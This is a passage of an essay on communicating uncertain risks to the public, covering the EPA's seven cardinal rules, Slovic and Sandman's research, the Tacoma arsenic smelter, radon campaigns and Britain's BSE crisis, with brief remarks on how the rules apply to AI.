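# Communicating uncertain technological risks to the public, and what happens when the rules are applied to AI

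## The seven EPA rules and where they came from

Risk communication is the exchange of information and opinion about a hazard between those who assess or cause it, those exposed to it and those who make decisions about it. The hazard can be a chemical in drinking water, a disease in cattle or a new technology that nobody fully understands. In April 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published a short pamphlet on the subject, the *Seven Cardinal Rules of Risk Communication*. Vincent Covello, who went on to study public trust at Columbia University's Center for Risk Communication, wrote it with Frederick Allen, the associate director of EPA's Office of Policy Analysis. They had pollution in mind, and few of the people who now warn or reassure the public about artificial intelligence (AI) set out to follow their rules. But AI presents much the same problem, because experts who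 are themselves unsure have to talk to people who did not choose the risk and may not trust them.

### Why agencies needed rules

Covello later looked back on the period with Peter Sandman, a professor of environmental journalism at Rutgers University. *Risk communication* (Covello and Sandman, 2001) describes the years before about 1985 as a stage in which American officials ignored the public. People were largely content to leave environmental policy to the authorities in the 1970s, but in the 1980s they wanted control back, and controversies grew whenever officials shut them out.

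The Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986 then made the issue urgent. It required companies to report the hazardous chemicals they stored, spilled or routinely released, and it gave anyone who asked the right to see the reports. Charles Elkins, the director of EPA's Office of Toxic Substances, expected information from more than a million factories, farms and other users of chemicals. In *Environmental Risk* (1987), a special issue of the agency's magazine, EPA Journal, he judged that American communities were not very ready for it. The first annual reports on routine emissions were due on 1 July 1988, about three months after the pamphlet came out.

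Elkins worried that people would take a tonnage as a measure of danger. He made up a newspaper story in which a widget factory dumps more than 200 tons of toxic chemicals into a river that supplies a city's drinking water. Even if every figure in such a story were correct, readers could not tell whether anyone was at risk, because that depends on how poisonous each chemical is and how much of it reaches people. The story would also surprise many readers, because few believed they lived near such a hazard. In polls by the Roper Organization, 76 per cent of Americans called chemical waste disposal a "most serious" environmental problem, but only 16 per cent thought that toxic waste lay close enough to their homes to threaten their own health.

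In the same issue of EPA Journal, Allen described a different gap, between how experts and the public rank risks. About 75 EPA managers and experts had ranked the risks from 31 environmental problems, and Allen compared their rankings with Roper polls from 1984 to 1986. Of 15 risks, the public ranked chemical waste disposal first, indoor air pollution tenth and global warming last. The EPA group considered hazardous waste sites a medium to low risk for the country as a whole, and ranked indoor air pollution and global warming relatively high. Allen found that EPA's actual priorities matched the public's list better than the experts'. He asked whether a government should spend where it can do the most measurable good or where people are most upset, and admitted that he had no clear answer.

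### The text and its two orders

Government health and environmental staff kept reprinting the seven rules for years. *A Primer on Principles and Practices* (Lum and Tinker, 1994) reprinted them for staff of the federal Agency for Toxic Substances and Disease Registry, and EPA included them in a 2002 toolkit for employees who work with residents near polluted sites. Both reprints keep the 1988 order. Many readers see a longer adaptation, Covello's *The EPA's Seven Cardinal Rules of Risk Communication*, which moves planning from second place to last and leaves the other six in sequence, so citing a rule only by its number is ambiguous.

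| Order of 1988 | Order in Covello's adaptation |
|---|---|
| Accept and involve the public as a partner | Accept and involve the public as a legitimate partner |
| Plan carefully and evaluate your efforts | Listen to the audience |
| Listen to the public's specific concerns | Be honest, frank, and open |
| Be honest, frank, and open | Coordinate and collaborate with other credible sources |
| Work with other credible sources | Meet the needs of the media |
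| Meet the needs of the media | Speak clearly and with compassion |
| Speak clearly and with compassion | Plan carefully and evaluate performance |

The guidelines that follow are those of the adaptation, and some of their phrasing may be later than 1988.

Involving the public as a partner rests on the democratic claim that people have a right to take part in decisions that affect their lives, their property and the things they value. Covello therefore wants communicators to bring a community in early, before anyone has made the important decisions, and to include every party with a stake. They should also make clear that the decision will depend on the public's concerns as well as on the size of the risk. Their aim should be to inform the public, not to calm people down or to talk instead of acting. Residents can also improve the assessment itself. EPA's *Risk Communication*, an undated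 guide for staff at polluted sites, points out that they know things assessors need, such as a site's history or the fact that local families eat a lot of one particular food.

Communicators can listen to the public through interviews, facilitated discussion groups, advisory groups, toll-free telephone numbers and surveys. They should not assume that they know what people think or want done. They should let people know they have been understood, and look for social or economic grievances that may lie behind a technical question. Covello argues that people who feel unheard will not listen in return.

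The rule on being honest, frank and open gives the most guidance on uncertainty. Communicators who do not know an answer should admit it and promise to come back with one. They should correct errors, release information as soon as possible with suitable reservations about its reliability, and neither minimise nor exaggerate the risk. They should cite ranges of estimates when possible and label worst-case estimates as such. They should also discuss the weaknesses in their data, including those found by other credible sources, and share more when in doubt. Covello's reason is that trust is hard to win and almost impossible to regain once lost, and that in the long run people judge an organisation by what it does.

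Working with other credible sources means deciding in advance who can best answer each question and, where possible, issuing statements jointly with university scientists, physicians, citizen advisory groups or trusted local officials. Covello thinks few things make risk communication harder than a public disagreement between credible sources.

The advice on working with the media is mostly practical. Communicators should be accessible, respect deadlines, supply background material and graphics, and build long-term relationships with particular reporters and editors. They should agree on the topic of an interview beforehand and stick to it, prepare a few positive key messages and repeat them several times, and avoid speculating. Covello expects journalists to care more about politics than about risk, and more about danger than about safety.

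To speak clearly and with compassion, communicators should use plain words, stories and pictures, and acknowledge that any illness, injury or death is a tragedy. They should respond to anger and fear with actions as well as words, explain what they are doing about the hazard, and promise only what they can deliver. They may compare risks to give a sense of scale, but should not ignore distinctions people care about. Comparing factory fumes with cigarettes, for instance, would ignore the fact that smokers choose to smoke.

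Finally, planning begins with an explicit objective, because informing people, reassuring them, changing their behaviour and solving a problem with them need different messages. Covello tells communicators to identify the subgroups in their audience, train technical staff to speak, pretest messages and evaluate the results.

### The research behind the rules

The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues had spent years asking people what they meant when they called something risky. For *Rating the Risks*, they asked four groups to rate the risk of 30 activities and technologies: members of the League of Women Voters, students, members of a community-service club called the Active Club, and experts. Each person gave the least risky item a 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so a 200 meant twenty times as risky. The League members and the students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest.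 The club members ranked it eighth, and the experts thought it much less risky than the lay groups did.

Slovic's group then found estimates of annual deaths for 25 of the 30 items. The experts' scores followed these estimates so closely that "risk" and "deaths per year" seemed to mean the same thing to them. The lay scores followed them only moderately, partly because of fear of disaster. When asked about an unusually bad year, almost 40 per cent of respondents expected nuclear power to kill more than 10,000 people, and over a quarter expected 100,000 deaths or more. The official Reactor Safety Study had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, not counting later cancers, and that the odds against it happening in the coming year were about two million to one.

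But most of the 30 items had little potential for disaster, so other qualities had to matter too. Slovic's group asked people to rate each item on nine qualities, such as whether those exposed had chosen the risk, whether they could control it and how much they dreaded it. Nuclear power scored at or near the bad end on all nine, while X-rays, which also involve radiation, did not. The researchers could predict the League members' and students' risk scores almost perfectly from the ratings for dread and lethality and people's own guesses about deaths in normal and disastrous years. None of the nine qualities was related to the experts' scores. The qualities overlapped a good deal, and a statistical analysis reduced them to two dimensions, which roughly correspond to dread and unfamiliarity. Slovic warned in *Perception of risk* (*Science*, 1987) that well-intended policies may fail if regulators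 do not understand how people think about risk.

Sandman turned these findings into the slogan that risk is hazard plus outrage. He had already told officials in *Explaining Environmental Risk* (1986), a booklet for EPA, that the public fears the wrong things only if death rates are all that matters. A year later, in EPA Journal, he proposed calling the death rate "hazard" and everything else that upsets people "outrage". His outrage factors include coercion, unfairness, lack of control, an arrogant or secretive agency, and the sense that pollution is morally wrong.

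In one example, Sandman compares two hazards. Hazard A kills 50 anonymous people a year, scattered across the country. Hazard B has a one in ten chance of wiping out a neighbourhood of 5,000 people in the next decade. Both have an expected toll of 50 deaths a year, since a tenth of 5,000 is 500 deaths over ten years. Sandman argues that most people would probably tolerate A and would certainly refuse B, and that they are not mistaken to do so.

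The sum is a metaphor, since Sandman offers no unit for measuring outrage, but Covello and Sandman are willing to take it literally. They hold that an official who makes a risk fairer or more voluntary has actually made it smaller. Their favourite example comes from the late 1980s, when medical waste washed up on beaches in the north-eastern United States. New Jersey officials kept telling people that it was not dangerous, and a battle followed. Rhode Island's health commissioner called it an outrage and promised to stop it at any cost, while adding that the danger to health was negligible. Residents then began to ask how much of their money the state meant to spend on such a small risk. Covello and Sandman are practitioners describing their own method, however, and they give no measurements of public opinion in either state.

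Sandman advises officials to reduce outrage about modest hazards and increase it about serious ones, as campaigners had done with drunk driving. Following this advice requires knowing which hazards are modest.

#### The deficit model

Sandman and Slovic were arguing against what was later called the deficit model, the view that the public disagrees with experts because it lacks information, so that supplying information will settle the matter. Traces of this view appear in the same issue of EPA Journal that carried Sandman's article. When asked why the public ranked risks differently from EPA, the agency's head, Lee Thomas, replied first that EPA needed to do a better job of communicating its knowledge. Allen also began with the public's lack of information, before he turned to the qualities that the experts had left out of their comparison.

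Milton Russell, an economist who had just left a senior post at EPA, went furthest in the other direction. He accepted that a country which follows public opinion may end up poorer and sicker than one which follows its experts, but he argued that people may knowingly prefer this and that they have the right to. On this view, a risk communicator succeeds when the public makes a well-informed choice, whatever that choice is.

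The deficit model is sometimes right. Covello and Sandman think better explanation helps when a hazard is large but uncontroversial, as with naturally occurring radon gas in houses, but does little for people who are already furious. They also doubt that ignorance is much of a barrier once people want to know something, because someone without a high-school diploma can work through a 300-page technical report to find the one paragraph that undermines it.

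#### The 1989 report

The fullest statement of the alternative came a year after the EPA rules, in a report by a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science. *Improving Risk Communication* noted that most people had understood risk communication as one-way messages from experts to everyone else. It redefined the term as an interactive process in which individuals, groups and institutions exchange information and opinion. Under its new test, communication succeeds if it improves understanding and leaves those involved satisfied that they are adequately informed within the limits of available knowledge, whether or not they agree with the communicator or each other.

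The committee cautioned that good communication will not always reduce conflict, because a decision that helps some people can hurt others, though bad communication nearly always makes things worse. It also noted that researchers had studied the wording of messages much more than the process of communication. The same caution applies to the EPA rules. Slovic's experiments are good evidence that people care about more than death counts, but they do not show that an agency that follows the seven rules will get better results than one that ignores them.

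### Conflicts between the rules

Covello does not rank the rules, and a communicator who tries to follow all of them will sometimes have to choose.

The advice to disclose early can conflict with the advice not to speculate. Under the honesty rule, a communicator should release information as soon as possible, lean toward sharing more, and speculate only with great caution. Under the media rule, a communicator should not speculate at all. These rules fit together easily enough for a well-studied chemical, because the communicator can publish the measurements and keep guesses private. But if guesses are all that anyone has, disclosing early means speculating. The conflict is sharper over worst cases. Lum and Tinker advise staff not to speculate about them, whereas Covello wants worst-case estimates disclosed and labelled.

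Joint messages raise a different difficulty, because honest experts often disagree. The National Research Council describes the case of ethylene dibromide, a pesticide found in grain products. In 1984 the head of EPA called it a long-term problem that existing guidelines were handling adequately. At about the same time, health officials in Massachusetts and Florida were taking contaminated food off the shelves. The agencies had plainly failed to follow the coordination rule, but *Problems of Risk Communication*, a chapter of the same report, records that the states' action forced the federal government to change its response, and that the leader of the Massachusetts team thought the whole country had benefited. If the agencies had agreed on a common message first, shoppers might have heard a calmer one and eaten more of the pesticide.

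A spokesperson who prepares three positive key messages and repeats them throughout an interview can also leave listeners with a false picture without saying anything false. Here too Lum and Tinker go further than the rules. Their list of things to avoid includes mentioning large negative numbers and telling people that there are no guarantees. That advice is hard to reconcile with being frank, especially when there are no guarantees. Legal advice can also discourage frankness. After a chemical release from a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia in 1985, the company had to decide how much to make public. The National Research Council observes that communications specialists usually advise releasing everything quickly, while lawyers almost always advise releasing as little as possible, for fear that the information will be used against their clients in court.

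The word "partner" implies more power than agencies usually mean to give. The National Research Council says plainly that openness does not ordinarily include the power to decide, and it wants agencies to explain the limits of participation at the outset. EPA also has difficulty with this rule. Its 2002 toolkit repeats that the goal is not to defuse public concerns, but then describes the ultimate goal of risk communication as helping a community "appropriately calibrate their level of outrage". An official who believes the risk is small can easily move from calibrating outrage to defusing concerns.

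### Legislators, and the guidance EPA uses now

The rules have two audiences, the public and the media. Covello's guidelines mention officials only as allies who might sign a joint statement, and there is no rule on how to inform legislators. Lum and Tinker come closest to offering one. They count elected officials among an agency's "publics" and suggest frequent telephone calls, personal visits, fact sheets and advance notice of news, but they don't say what a legislator needs to know to choose between bills.

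The gap existed despite trouble between Congress and the agencies, which Terry Davies of the Conservation Foundation, an environmental research group, described in EPA Journal. Members of Congress believed that agencies were stalling, so they wrote ever more detailed laws. The details were often unworkable, the agencies carried them out badly, and Congress trusted the agencies even less. Some of the seven rules, above all honesty, plainly apply to such a relationship. Others, such as the partnership rule, do not, because legislators already have the power that rule is meant to share and must answer to voters for using it. More recent guidance from the Interstate Technology and Regulatory Council (ITRC), which supports state environmental programmes, treats decision-makers within an agency as a separate audience and notes that many are not experts in the subject, but it does not extend this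 to legislatures.

EPA now works from its *SALT Framework* (2021), which stands for strategy, action, learning and tools. A lecture by EPA (2025) shows that the agency was still teaching the framework in October 2025. The framework defines risk communication as giving people what they need to make informed, independent judgements about risks. This sounds more one-way than the 1989 definition, though EPA adds that the process works best when the agency also listens and learns. In the first section on strategy, EPA explicitly rejects the deficit model, telling its staff that decades of research have disproved the idea that facts alone will change people's beliefs and behaviour.

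SALT keeps much of the old advice under other headings. It still calls for empathy, candour about what the agency does not know, and joint statements with physicians or university scientists. The planning rule has expanded the most. Staff set measurable objectives, such as a rise in the share of residents who report trusting EPA on health, write down what they expect to happen, and later compare that with what happened. There is no longer a separate section on the press, and there is still none on legislators. EPA's website also lists older documents, including a workbook and a guide to "message mapping", both from 2007.

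### Technologies without an accident record

All of this is easier when someone can count the victims. Slovic's group had good statistics for commercial aviation and handguns because the deaths were known. For nuclear power stations they had to rely on inferences about processes that engineers only partly understood, and for food colouring they found no estimate. When a technology has no accident record, communicators have no death rate to report and nothing to use in its place.

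Disputes over how chemicals cause harm make the risks even harder to estimate. Much of what regulators knew about chemicals in the 1980s came from studies of rats given high doses. To estimate the risk to people at low doses, an assessor has to assume something about how the chemical causes harm, and two competent assessors may make different assumptions, which can lead to very different results. When the Department of Energy proposed to burn mixed radioactive and hazardous waste at its Rocky Flats plant near Denver, residents had three risk assessments to choose from. According to EPA Journal, a coalition of scientists who lived nearby alleged that the Colorado health department had underestimated the risk by a factor of 160 billion. EPA's coordinator answered that the coalition had assumed a chain of nearly impossible events. Covello and Sandman concede that an assessment may show only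 that a risk lies somewhere between serious and nonexistent, and that a government may have to decide whether to act before anyone can narrow that range.

AI fits this description, at least for the gravest harms that people fear from it. Smaller harms have already happened, and some can be counted. A permanent loss of human control over AI has not happened, so its likelihood can't be estimated from past cases. Researchers dispute how it would happen and how much tests of today's systems reveal about future ones, and eminent experts disagree widely about how likely it is. This is a particular problem for Sandman's scheme, which offers no way to settle who is right. Someone who thinks the hazard is tiny will see a public warning as an attempt to manufacture outrage, while someone who thinks it is enormous will see reassurance as an attempt to suppress outrage.

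Two older sets of cases test the rules on hazards that are better understood now than they were at the time. The Tacoma smelter, where EPA asked residents to help weigh a cancer risk against local jobs, tests partnership, and household radon tests planning and evaluation. In Britain, mad cow disease tests honesty about uncertainty, and genetically modified crops test whether officials listened. Among the AI cases, the International AI Safety Report bears on honesty and on coordination between credible sources, and warnings of human extinction bear on the guidelines about worst cases and exaggeration. Studies that compare different messages about AI test clear and compassionate speech and the advice to pretest. The rules have a gap where the audience is legislators, and briefings on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at essentially all cognitive tasks, show what happens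 there. Citizens' panels, surveys and votes test partnership and listening. AI companies' incident reports test early disclosure and the correction of errors, and news coverage tests the rule on the media.

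## The Tacoma smelter and household radon

EPA began trying some of these ideas before it published the rules. In 1983 it asked people living near a copper smelter in Tacoma, Washington, to help decide how much cancer risk was acceptable for the sake of local jobs. A few years later it paid researchers to compare ways of telling homeowners about radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the soil. People were angry about the smelter but mostly uninterested in radon.

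### Arsenic and jobs in Tacoma

The mining company Asarco had run the smelter since 1905. It employed 575 people and brought about $35 million a year into the local economy, according to Time's *The EPA poses a choice between cancer risks and jobs*. EPA estimated that the smelter also put more than 310 tons of arsenic into the air each year and that about four people a year died of lung cancer as a result, according to Randolph's *What Cost a Life?* (Los Angeles Times, August 1983). EPA wanted Asarco to spend $4.5 million on hoods over two vats of molten metal, which would cut the emissions by almost half and the deaths to about one a year. Deaths would fall more sharply than emissions, probably because fumes that escape near the ground reach more people than smoke from a tall chimney. EPA's specialists thought anything stricter would probably force the smelter to close.

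The Clean Air Act left the decision to EPA's administrator, William Ruckelshaus. Rather than announce it from Washington, he planned to hold four workshops and a public hearing before deciding. He said it would be "at best arrogant and at worst inexcusable" to tell the people of Tacoma what risk was acceptable, according to a New York Times editorial quoted in Crosscut's *Memories of toxic rain in Ruston* (2010). He also hoped to draw national attention to a kind of trade-off that regulators usually make out of public view.

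Critics thought Ruckelshaus was making people choose between their neighbours' jobs and their neighbours' health. The New York Times compared the residents to a Roman emperor turning his thumb up or down over a beaten gladiator. A newspaper in nearby Bellevue asked who would speak for the man with lung cancer. Ruckelshaus, who had little patience with the criticism, told Randolph that people had demanded to be involved and, now that he had involved them, were telling him not to ask the question.

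#### The disputed estimate

The four deaths were a projection. Estimates of this kind usually start from the cancer rate among heavily exposed workers and assume that the risk shrinks in proportion to the dose but never reaches zero at any exposure. EPA and the National Cancer Institute both held that arsenic has no safe threshold. Lawrence Lindquist, the smelter's manager, held that it does, and said he had yet to see any scientific evidence that arsenic causes cancer. That claim was hard to reconcile with a study of Asarco's retirees, who had died of lung cancer at eight times the normal rate.

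Samuel Milham, head of epidemiology at the state's health department, raised a more serious objection. He accepted that arsenic had given smelter workers cancer, but he called EPA's projections for everyone else "baloney" because he had looked for extra lung cancers among residents who did not work at the smelter and found none. Dana Davoli, an EPA scientist in Seattle, answered that if anyone could document the increase, it would already be too late.

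Milham's searches could not have shown whether EPA's estimate was right or several times too high. Between 71 and 94 people a year died of lung cancer in the area in the 1970s. When about 80 deaths are expected, chance typically moves the count by about nine in either direction. Four extra deaths would not stand out in any one year, and one extra death a year would be very hard to find even over several decades.

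#### What residents asked instead

EPA had offered a choice between keeping the smelter with hoods and accepting one death a year, and demanding more and risking the jobs. Many people rejected that choice. Linda Tanz, who worked on environmental issues for the Tacoma League of Women Voters, pointed out that EPA had simply cleaned up the city's drinking water when it found it contaminated, and asked why it did not do the same with the air. Charlie Davis, a contractor who lived downwind, thought somebody should be able to catch some of the arsenic and use it. He and his wife were also tired of not growing vegetables because of the fallout.

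When EPA gave residents a say, they brought up their vegetable gardens, a part of the hazard that the agency's choice between jobs and lung cancer had left out. The soil turned out to matter a great deal. Pollution from the smelter settled over more than 1,000 square miles, according to the Washington Department of Ecology's *Asarco Tacoma Smelter Site*, and arsenic and lead remain in the ground. Under EPA's supervision, Asarco later sampled the soil at 3,570 properties and replaced it at 2,436 of them, according to the department's history of the site, *Tacoma Smelter Plume*.

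Not everyone wanted a say. Davis thought engineers and elected officials should decide. Lester Lave, an economist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Randolph that people no longer believed experts who said something was safe, but found it too painful to make such decisions themselves.

Ruckelshaus followed part of what the later rules advise on partnership. He consulted people before the final decision and published an uncomfortable number. But EPA had already drawn up the options and, as its press officer in Seattle admitted, had not worked out what it would do with the answers. The agency might commission a poll or count the speakers at the hearing, and one official had suggested a vote by postcard. The National Research Council's later advice to explain the limits of participation at the outset would have helped here.

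Vagueness about power also left room for suspicion. Ruckelshaus had come to EPA from the timber company Weyerhaeuser, and a Weyerhaeuser subsidiary was spending $100 million to redevelop parts of downtown Tacoma. Brian Baird, who led a local environmental group, worried that business interests wanted environmentalists to take the blame for closing a dirty factory. Ruckelshaus said that the choice of Tacoma was a coincidence and that he had not heard from Weyerhaeuser about the smelter.

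Nobody found out how he would have weighed the residents' views, because Asarco closed the smelter in 1985, when copper prices were low, before EPA had issued a final standard. The case therefore can't show whether consultation leads to better decisions, or to decisions people accept more readily. Randolph's interviews also predate most of the consultation, so they record how people reacted to being asked but not what they thought after hearing the evidence.

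### A hazard that angered nobody

EPA estimated that radon caused between 5,000 and 20,000 lung cancer deaths a year in the United States, compared with about four from the smelter. The agency had no authority over radon in homes, so it could only inform people and hope that they would test their houses and, if necessary, repair them.

Ann Fisher, who directed EPA's risk communication projects, wrote in EPA Journal that very few New Jersey residents had even considered testing for radon, although reporters had covered it heavily there. The state's environmental department had feared that requests for help would overwhelm it. *Public Response to the Risk from Geological Radon* (Sandman, Weinstein and Klotz, 1987) reported that apathy was the most common reaction in a survey of 800 people across the state and another 141 who were potentially at risk or had already responded to information about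 radon.

*An Evaluation Of Strategies For Promoting Effective Radon Mitigation* (Doyle, McClelland and colleagues, 1990) lists reasons for this. Radon has no colour, smell or taste. It is natural, so there is no one to blame. Most people have lived in their houses for years without any sign of harm, and any cancer will appear long after the exposure. The deaths occur one at a time, and no doctor can trace a particular death to radon. In Sandman's terms, radon is a large hazard that produces almost no outrage.

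### New York: six ways to explain a reading

New York State's energy research agency was already measuring radon in about 2,300 single-family homes, chosen at random within seven geological areas. It had promised the owners their readings, but state officials did not know how to explain the numbers without frightening people or leaving them indifferent. EPA paid for an experiment to find out how to do this.

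The researchers wrote four booklets that differed in two ways (Johnson and Fisher, 1989, *Conventional Wisdom on Risk Communication and Evidence from a Field Experiment*). Two gave numbers, such as the likely range of lung cancers per 1,000 people exposed to a given level, and two described the risk without numbers. Within each pair, one booklet told owners what to do at each level (the "command" tone), and the other encouraged them to judge for themselves (the "cajole" tone). Other owners received EPA's own *Citizen's Guide* or a one-page fact sheet. Interviewers telephoned the owners in the summer of 1986, before the owners had any results, and again shortly after the first readings and the written materials went out in December.

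No booklet did best at everything. The cajoling booklet without numbers improved scores on a radon quiz the most. The two booklets with numbers did the most to match people's sense of their own risk to their radon readings. The command booklets and the *Citizen's Guide* did the most to reduce people's demand for further information. A communicator therefore has to follow the planning rule and decide what the booklet is for before choosing the best one. The same difficulty arises when testing messages about AI, and most of those tests measure opinions.

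The fact sheet did badly on all the main measures. Smith, Desvousges and colleagues conclude in *Can public information programs affect risk perceptions?* (reprinted 2022) that officials should not give people minimal information to avoid alarm, since doing so can cause it. This gives some experimental support to the honesty rule's advice to share more when in doubt, at least for a hazard with a measurable dose.

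Overall, the owners became less worried. Before the readings they rated the seriousness of their radon risk at 4.2 on average on a scale from 1 to 10, and afterwards at 3.4. That was the right direction, because most of the readings were low. Johnson and Fisher also estimated how much the new information counted. They treated each person's later rating as a weighted average of the earlier rating and the message that the person took from the materials:

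later rating = w × earlier rating + (1 − w) × perceived message

In the version Johnson and Fisher report, w was about 0.29, so the new message counted for more than twice as much as the old opinion. Their estimates also suggest that people took the message to mean a risk about ten times higher than the technical figures implied, though the two warn that this comparison rests on many assumptions. Doyle and colleagues cite a study that found the opposite error in other homeowners, who had underestimated their radon risk by orders of magnitude. It is hard to measure a perceived risk well enough to say whether it is correct.

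The experiment had other limits. Everyone in it had agreed to have monitors installed, so it provides little evidence about people who ignore radon altogether. Because every group received some information, the experiment also couldn't rule out that part of the fall in concern came from being asked twice. In fact, ratings of the risk from hazardous waste fell too, from 4.3 to 3.6, although the owners had learned nothing new about it. Johnson and Fisher interpreted this as reassurance spreading from one hazard to a similar one.

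The researchers could not at first say who had repaired their homes, because they had told owners to wait for readings that covered a full year. Later work on the same panel filled part of this gap. EPA recommended action at 4 picocuries per litre of air, a measure of radioactivity, although a house at 3.9 is practically as dangerous as one at 4.1. Smith's group found that when a booklet gave such guideline levels without numbers for the risk, people could treat them as thresholds and react sharply to small differences around them. But Smith, Desvousges and Payne (1995), in *Do Risk Information Programs Promote Mitigating Behavior?*, found that firm instructions combined with an emphasis on a threshold seemed to make owners more likely to repair their houses, even though the threshold gave them a slightly false picture of the risk.

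### Maryland: persuading people to test

The New Yorkers had received their monitors free, but most Americans had to decide to buy a test. The Maryland study examined how to persuade them. For *Communicating radon risks effectively* (1989), Desvousges, Rink and Smith worked with EPA and the state's environment department on programmes that other places could copy on a small budget. They chose three communities with high radon levels. Hagerstown had a media campaign during the winter heating season, with radio announcements and leaflets in utility bills. Frederick had the same campaign, plus posters, slide presentations to local groups and a radon awareness week sponsored by local government. Randallstown had no special programme and served as the comparison.

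The researchers telephoned 500 randomly selected homeowners in each community before the campaign and surveyed them again afterwards. The first interview might itself prompt someone to buy a radon test, so they also interviewed a new sample of 500 in each community at the end. Desvousges, Smith and Rink, in a later paper with the same title (reprinted 2022), report the changes relative to Randallstown. In Frederick, knowledge and favourable attitudes to testing each rose by 15 percentage points, and testing rose by 8.2 points. In Hagerstown, favourable attitudes rose by 8 points, but the researchers detected no increase in testing.

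The media campaign changed some minds but very little behaviour. Adding local events and sponsors made a real difference, which fits the rule about working with other credible sources, though the study can't separate the effect of who delivered the message from the effect of hearing it more often. The Research Triangle Institute's final report says that the intensive effort raised the share of homeowners who had tested from 5 to 15 per cent. It calls this very successful as marketing, but perhaps not good enough for public health.

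Each approach was also tried in only one town. A survey of 500 people estimates the change within a town fairly well, but it can't separate the programme's effect from other differences between Frederick and the other towns. Another limitation is that testing for radon does not remove it.

### From a test to a repair

A bigger campaign around Washington, D.C., led many people to buy radon tests but few to repair their homes. *Communicating the risk from radon* (1991) describes how a television station broadcast special news reports and announcements about radon and advertised cut-price test kits at a supermarket chain. People bought more than 100,000 kits. Doyle and colleagues then sent a survey to 920 households that had bought them. They estimated that about 33,000 homes in the area had at least five times the radon level at which EPA recommended action, and that the campaign had led people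 in only 1.2 per cent of these homes, or about 400, to take convincing steps to reduce it. Only about a third of those households tested again to see whether the repair had worked.

Part of their explanation is the number of steps involved. An owner has to buy a kit, use it and post it, read the result, recognise a possible problem, do a longer test, confirm the problem, fix it and test again. If 70 per cent of people got through each of these eight steps, only about 6 per cent would finish. EPA's pamphlets may have made things worse by mentioning simple measures such as opening basement windows and sealing cracks. Many owners with very high readings seem to have tried these instead of hiring a contractor, despite warnings that one such measure would probably not be enough.

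Home buyers behaved differently. Doyle and colleagues telephoned 303 recent buyers in Boulder County, Colorado, which had had no intensive radon campaign and had no state law on radon. Over 40 per cent of the homes had been tested around the time of the sale, often because an estate agent had supplied information. Of the tested homes above EPA's action level, 54 per cent were repaired as part of the sale.

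The two percentages are not directly comparable. The Washington figure covers all badly affected homes, including those whose owners never bought a kit, while the Boulder figure covers only tested homes and includes much milder cases. If high-radon homes in Boulder were as likely to be tested as others, a little over a fifth of all affected homes were repaired. The gap is still very large, though the Boulder result rests on roughly 120 tested homes in one county, and the buyers may have differed from people in Washington in other ways. A sale gives people a deadline, an adviser and a reason to bargain over defects. Doyle and colleagues recommended giving buyers radon information at that point, or requiring a test and disclosure of the result. They admitted that this would work slowly, because each house has to be sold first.

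None of this would have helped much in Tacoma, where people were already paying attention. They wanted to know who would decide, whether they could trust the numbers and why there were only two options, and a better leaflet would not have answered those questions. Homeowners with radon had full control over the decision and nobody to be angry with, so a public hearing would have offered them little. They needed a prompt at the right moment and clear instructions. Covello and Sandman's view that explanation works best on uncontroversial hazards is only half right for radon, because explanation improved understanding but did not reliably lead to action. *Promoting Remedial Response to the Risk of Radon* (1989), a study that Sandman worked on, similarly found that New Jersey homeowners who already had high readings were well informed but more often too optimistic than too alarmed.

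EPA put the chance of lung cancer from a lifetime's exposure to radon at 4 picocuries per litre at between 1 and 5 per cent. Someone can understand that figure and still prefer to spend the money on something else, so inaction does not always mean that communication has failed. A campaign that leaves that person well informed meets the National Research Council's test, but not the standard of an agency trying to prevent thousands of deaths. Alan Carlin, EPA's project officer for the Doyle study, asked in his foreword what a government should do when people do not think that protecting themselves is worth the bother, but he did not answer the question.

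Later studies suggest the gap has lasted. In *Radon awareness, testing, and remediation survey among New York State residents* (2000), 82 per cent of 1,209 people had heard of radon, 21 per cent knew much about it, and only 15 per cent of those who had heard of it had tested their homes. An Irish experiment with 1,700 adults, *Using information provision and interactive risk maps to motivate testing for radon* (2023), points to one reason. Information about radon made people more likely to believe exposure would harm them, but no more likely to think they were exposed.

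## Mad cow disease and genetically modified crops in Britain

British officials spent much of the decade after 1986 trying to stop people worrying about beef, whereas American officials wanted people to worry more about radon. The British officials were not working from the EPA rules.

### Ten years of reassurance about beef

Government vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, in November 1986. It destroys the brains of cattle, which caught it from feed containing the remains of other animals. Nobody knew whether people could catch it. The best guide was scrapie, a similar disease of sheep. People in Britain had eaten sheep from infected flocks for more than two centuries with no sign of harm, and many scientists thought BSE was scrapie that had spread to cattle.

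A working party under the Oxford zoologist Richard Southwood relied partly on this comparison. In February 1989 it concluded that BSE was most unlikely to affect human health, but added that the consequences would be extremely serious if this conclusion was wrong. In November the government banned the cattle organs most likely to carry infection, including the brain and spinal cord, from human food. Given what scientists knew in 1989, it was reasonable to think the risk was small, and the ban was a sensible precaution.

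For years ministers cited Southwood's reassuring conclusion in public and tended to leave out the warning attached to it. In May 1990, vets diagnosed a similar disease in a pet cat. Cats were not known to catch scrapie, so the comparison with sheep looked weaker. That same month the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of the cameras, and the government's Chief Medical Officer, Donald Acheson, said that beef was safe to eat. Acheson's successor gave a similar assurance in 1993. These assurances depended on slaughterhouses removing the banned organs, but in 1995 inspectors found pieces of spinal cord still attached to some carcasses.

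By March 1996 doctors had found ten unusually young people with a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (CJD), a fatal brain disease. On 20 March the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, reported the conclusions of the government's advisory committee on these diseases to the House of Commons, stressing that its members were leading practitioners and not government scientists (Hansard, 1996). According to the Department of Health's *CJD and Public Health* (1996), the committee thought the most likely explanation was that the patients had been exposed to BSE before the offal ban, and that the current risk from eating beef was probably extremely small.

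Taken by itself, this was fairly good risk communication. Dorrell gave the source of the advice, said how sure the advisers were and separated past exposure from present risk. But he was speaking after years of assurances that beef was safe, and few people were ready to believe what he said about present risk. The European Union banned British beef the same year. By September 2000 there had been more than 80 cases, according to the Health Foundation's *BSE outbreak*, and the British total reached 178, far fewer than some scientists had feared in the late 1990s.

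### What the Phillips inquiry concluded

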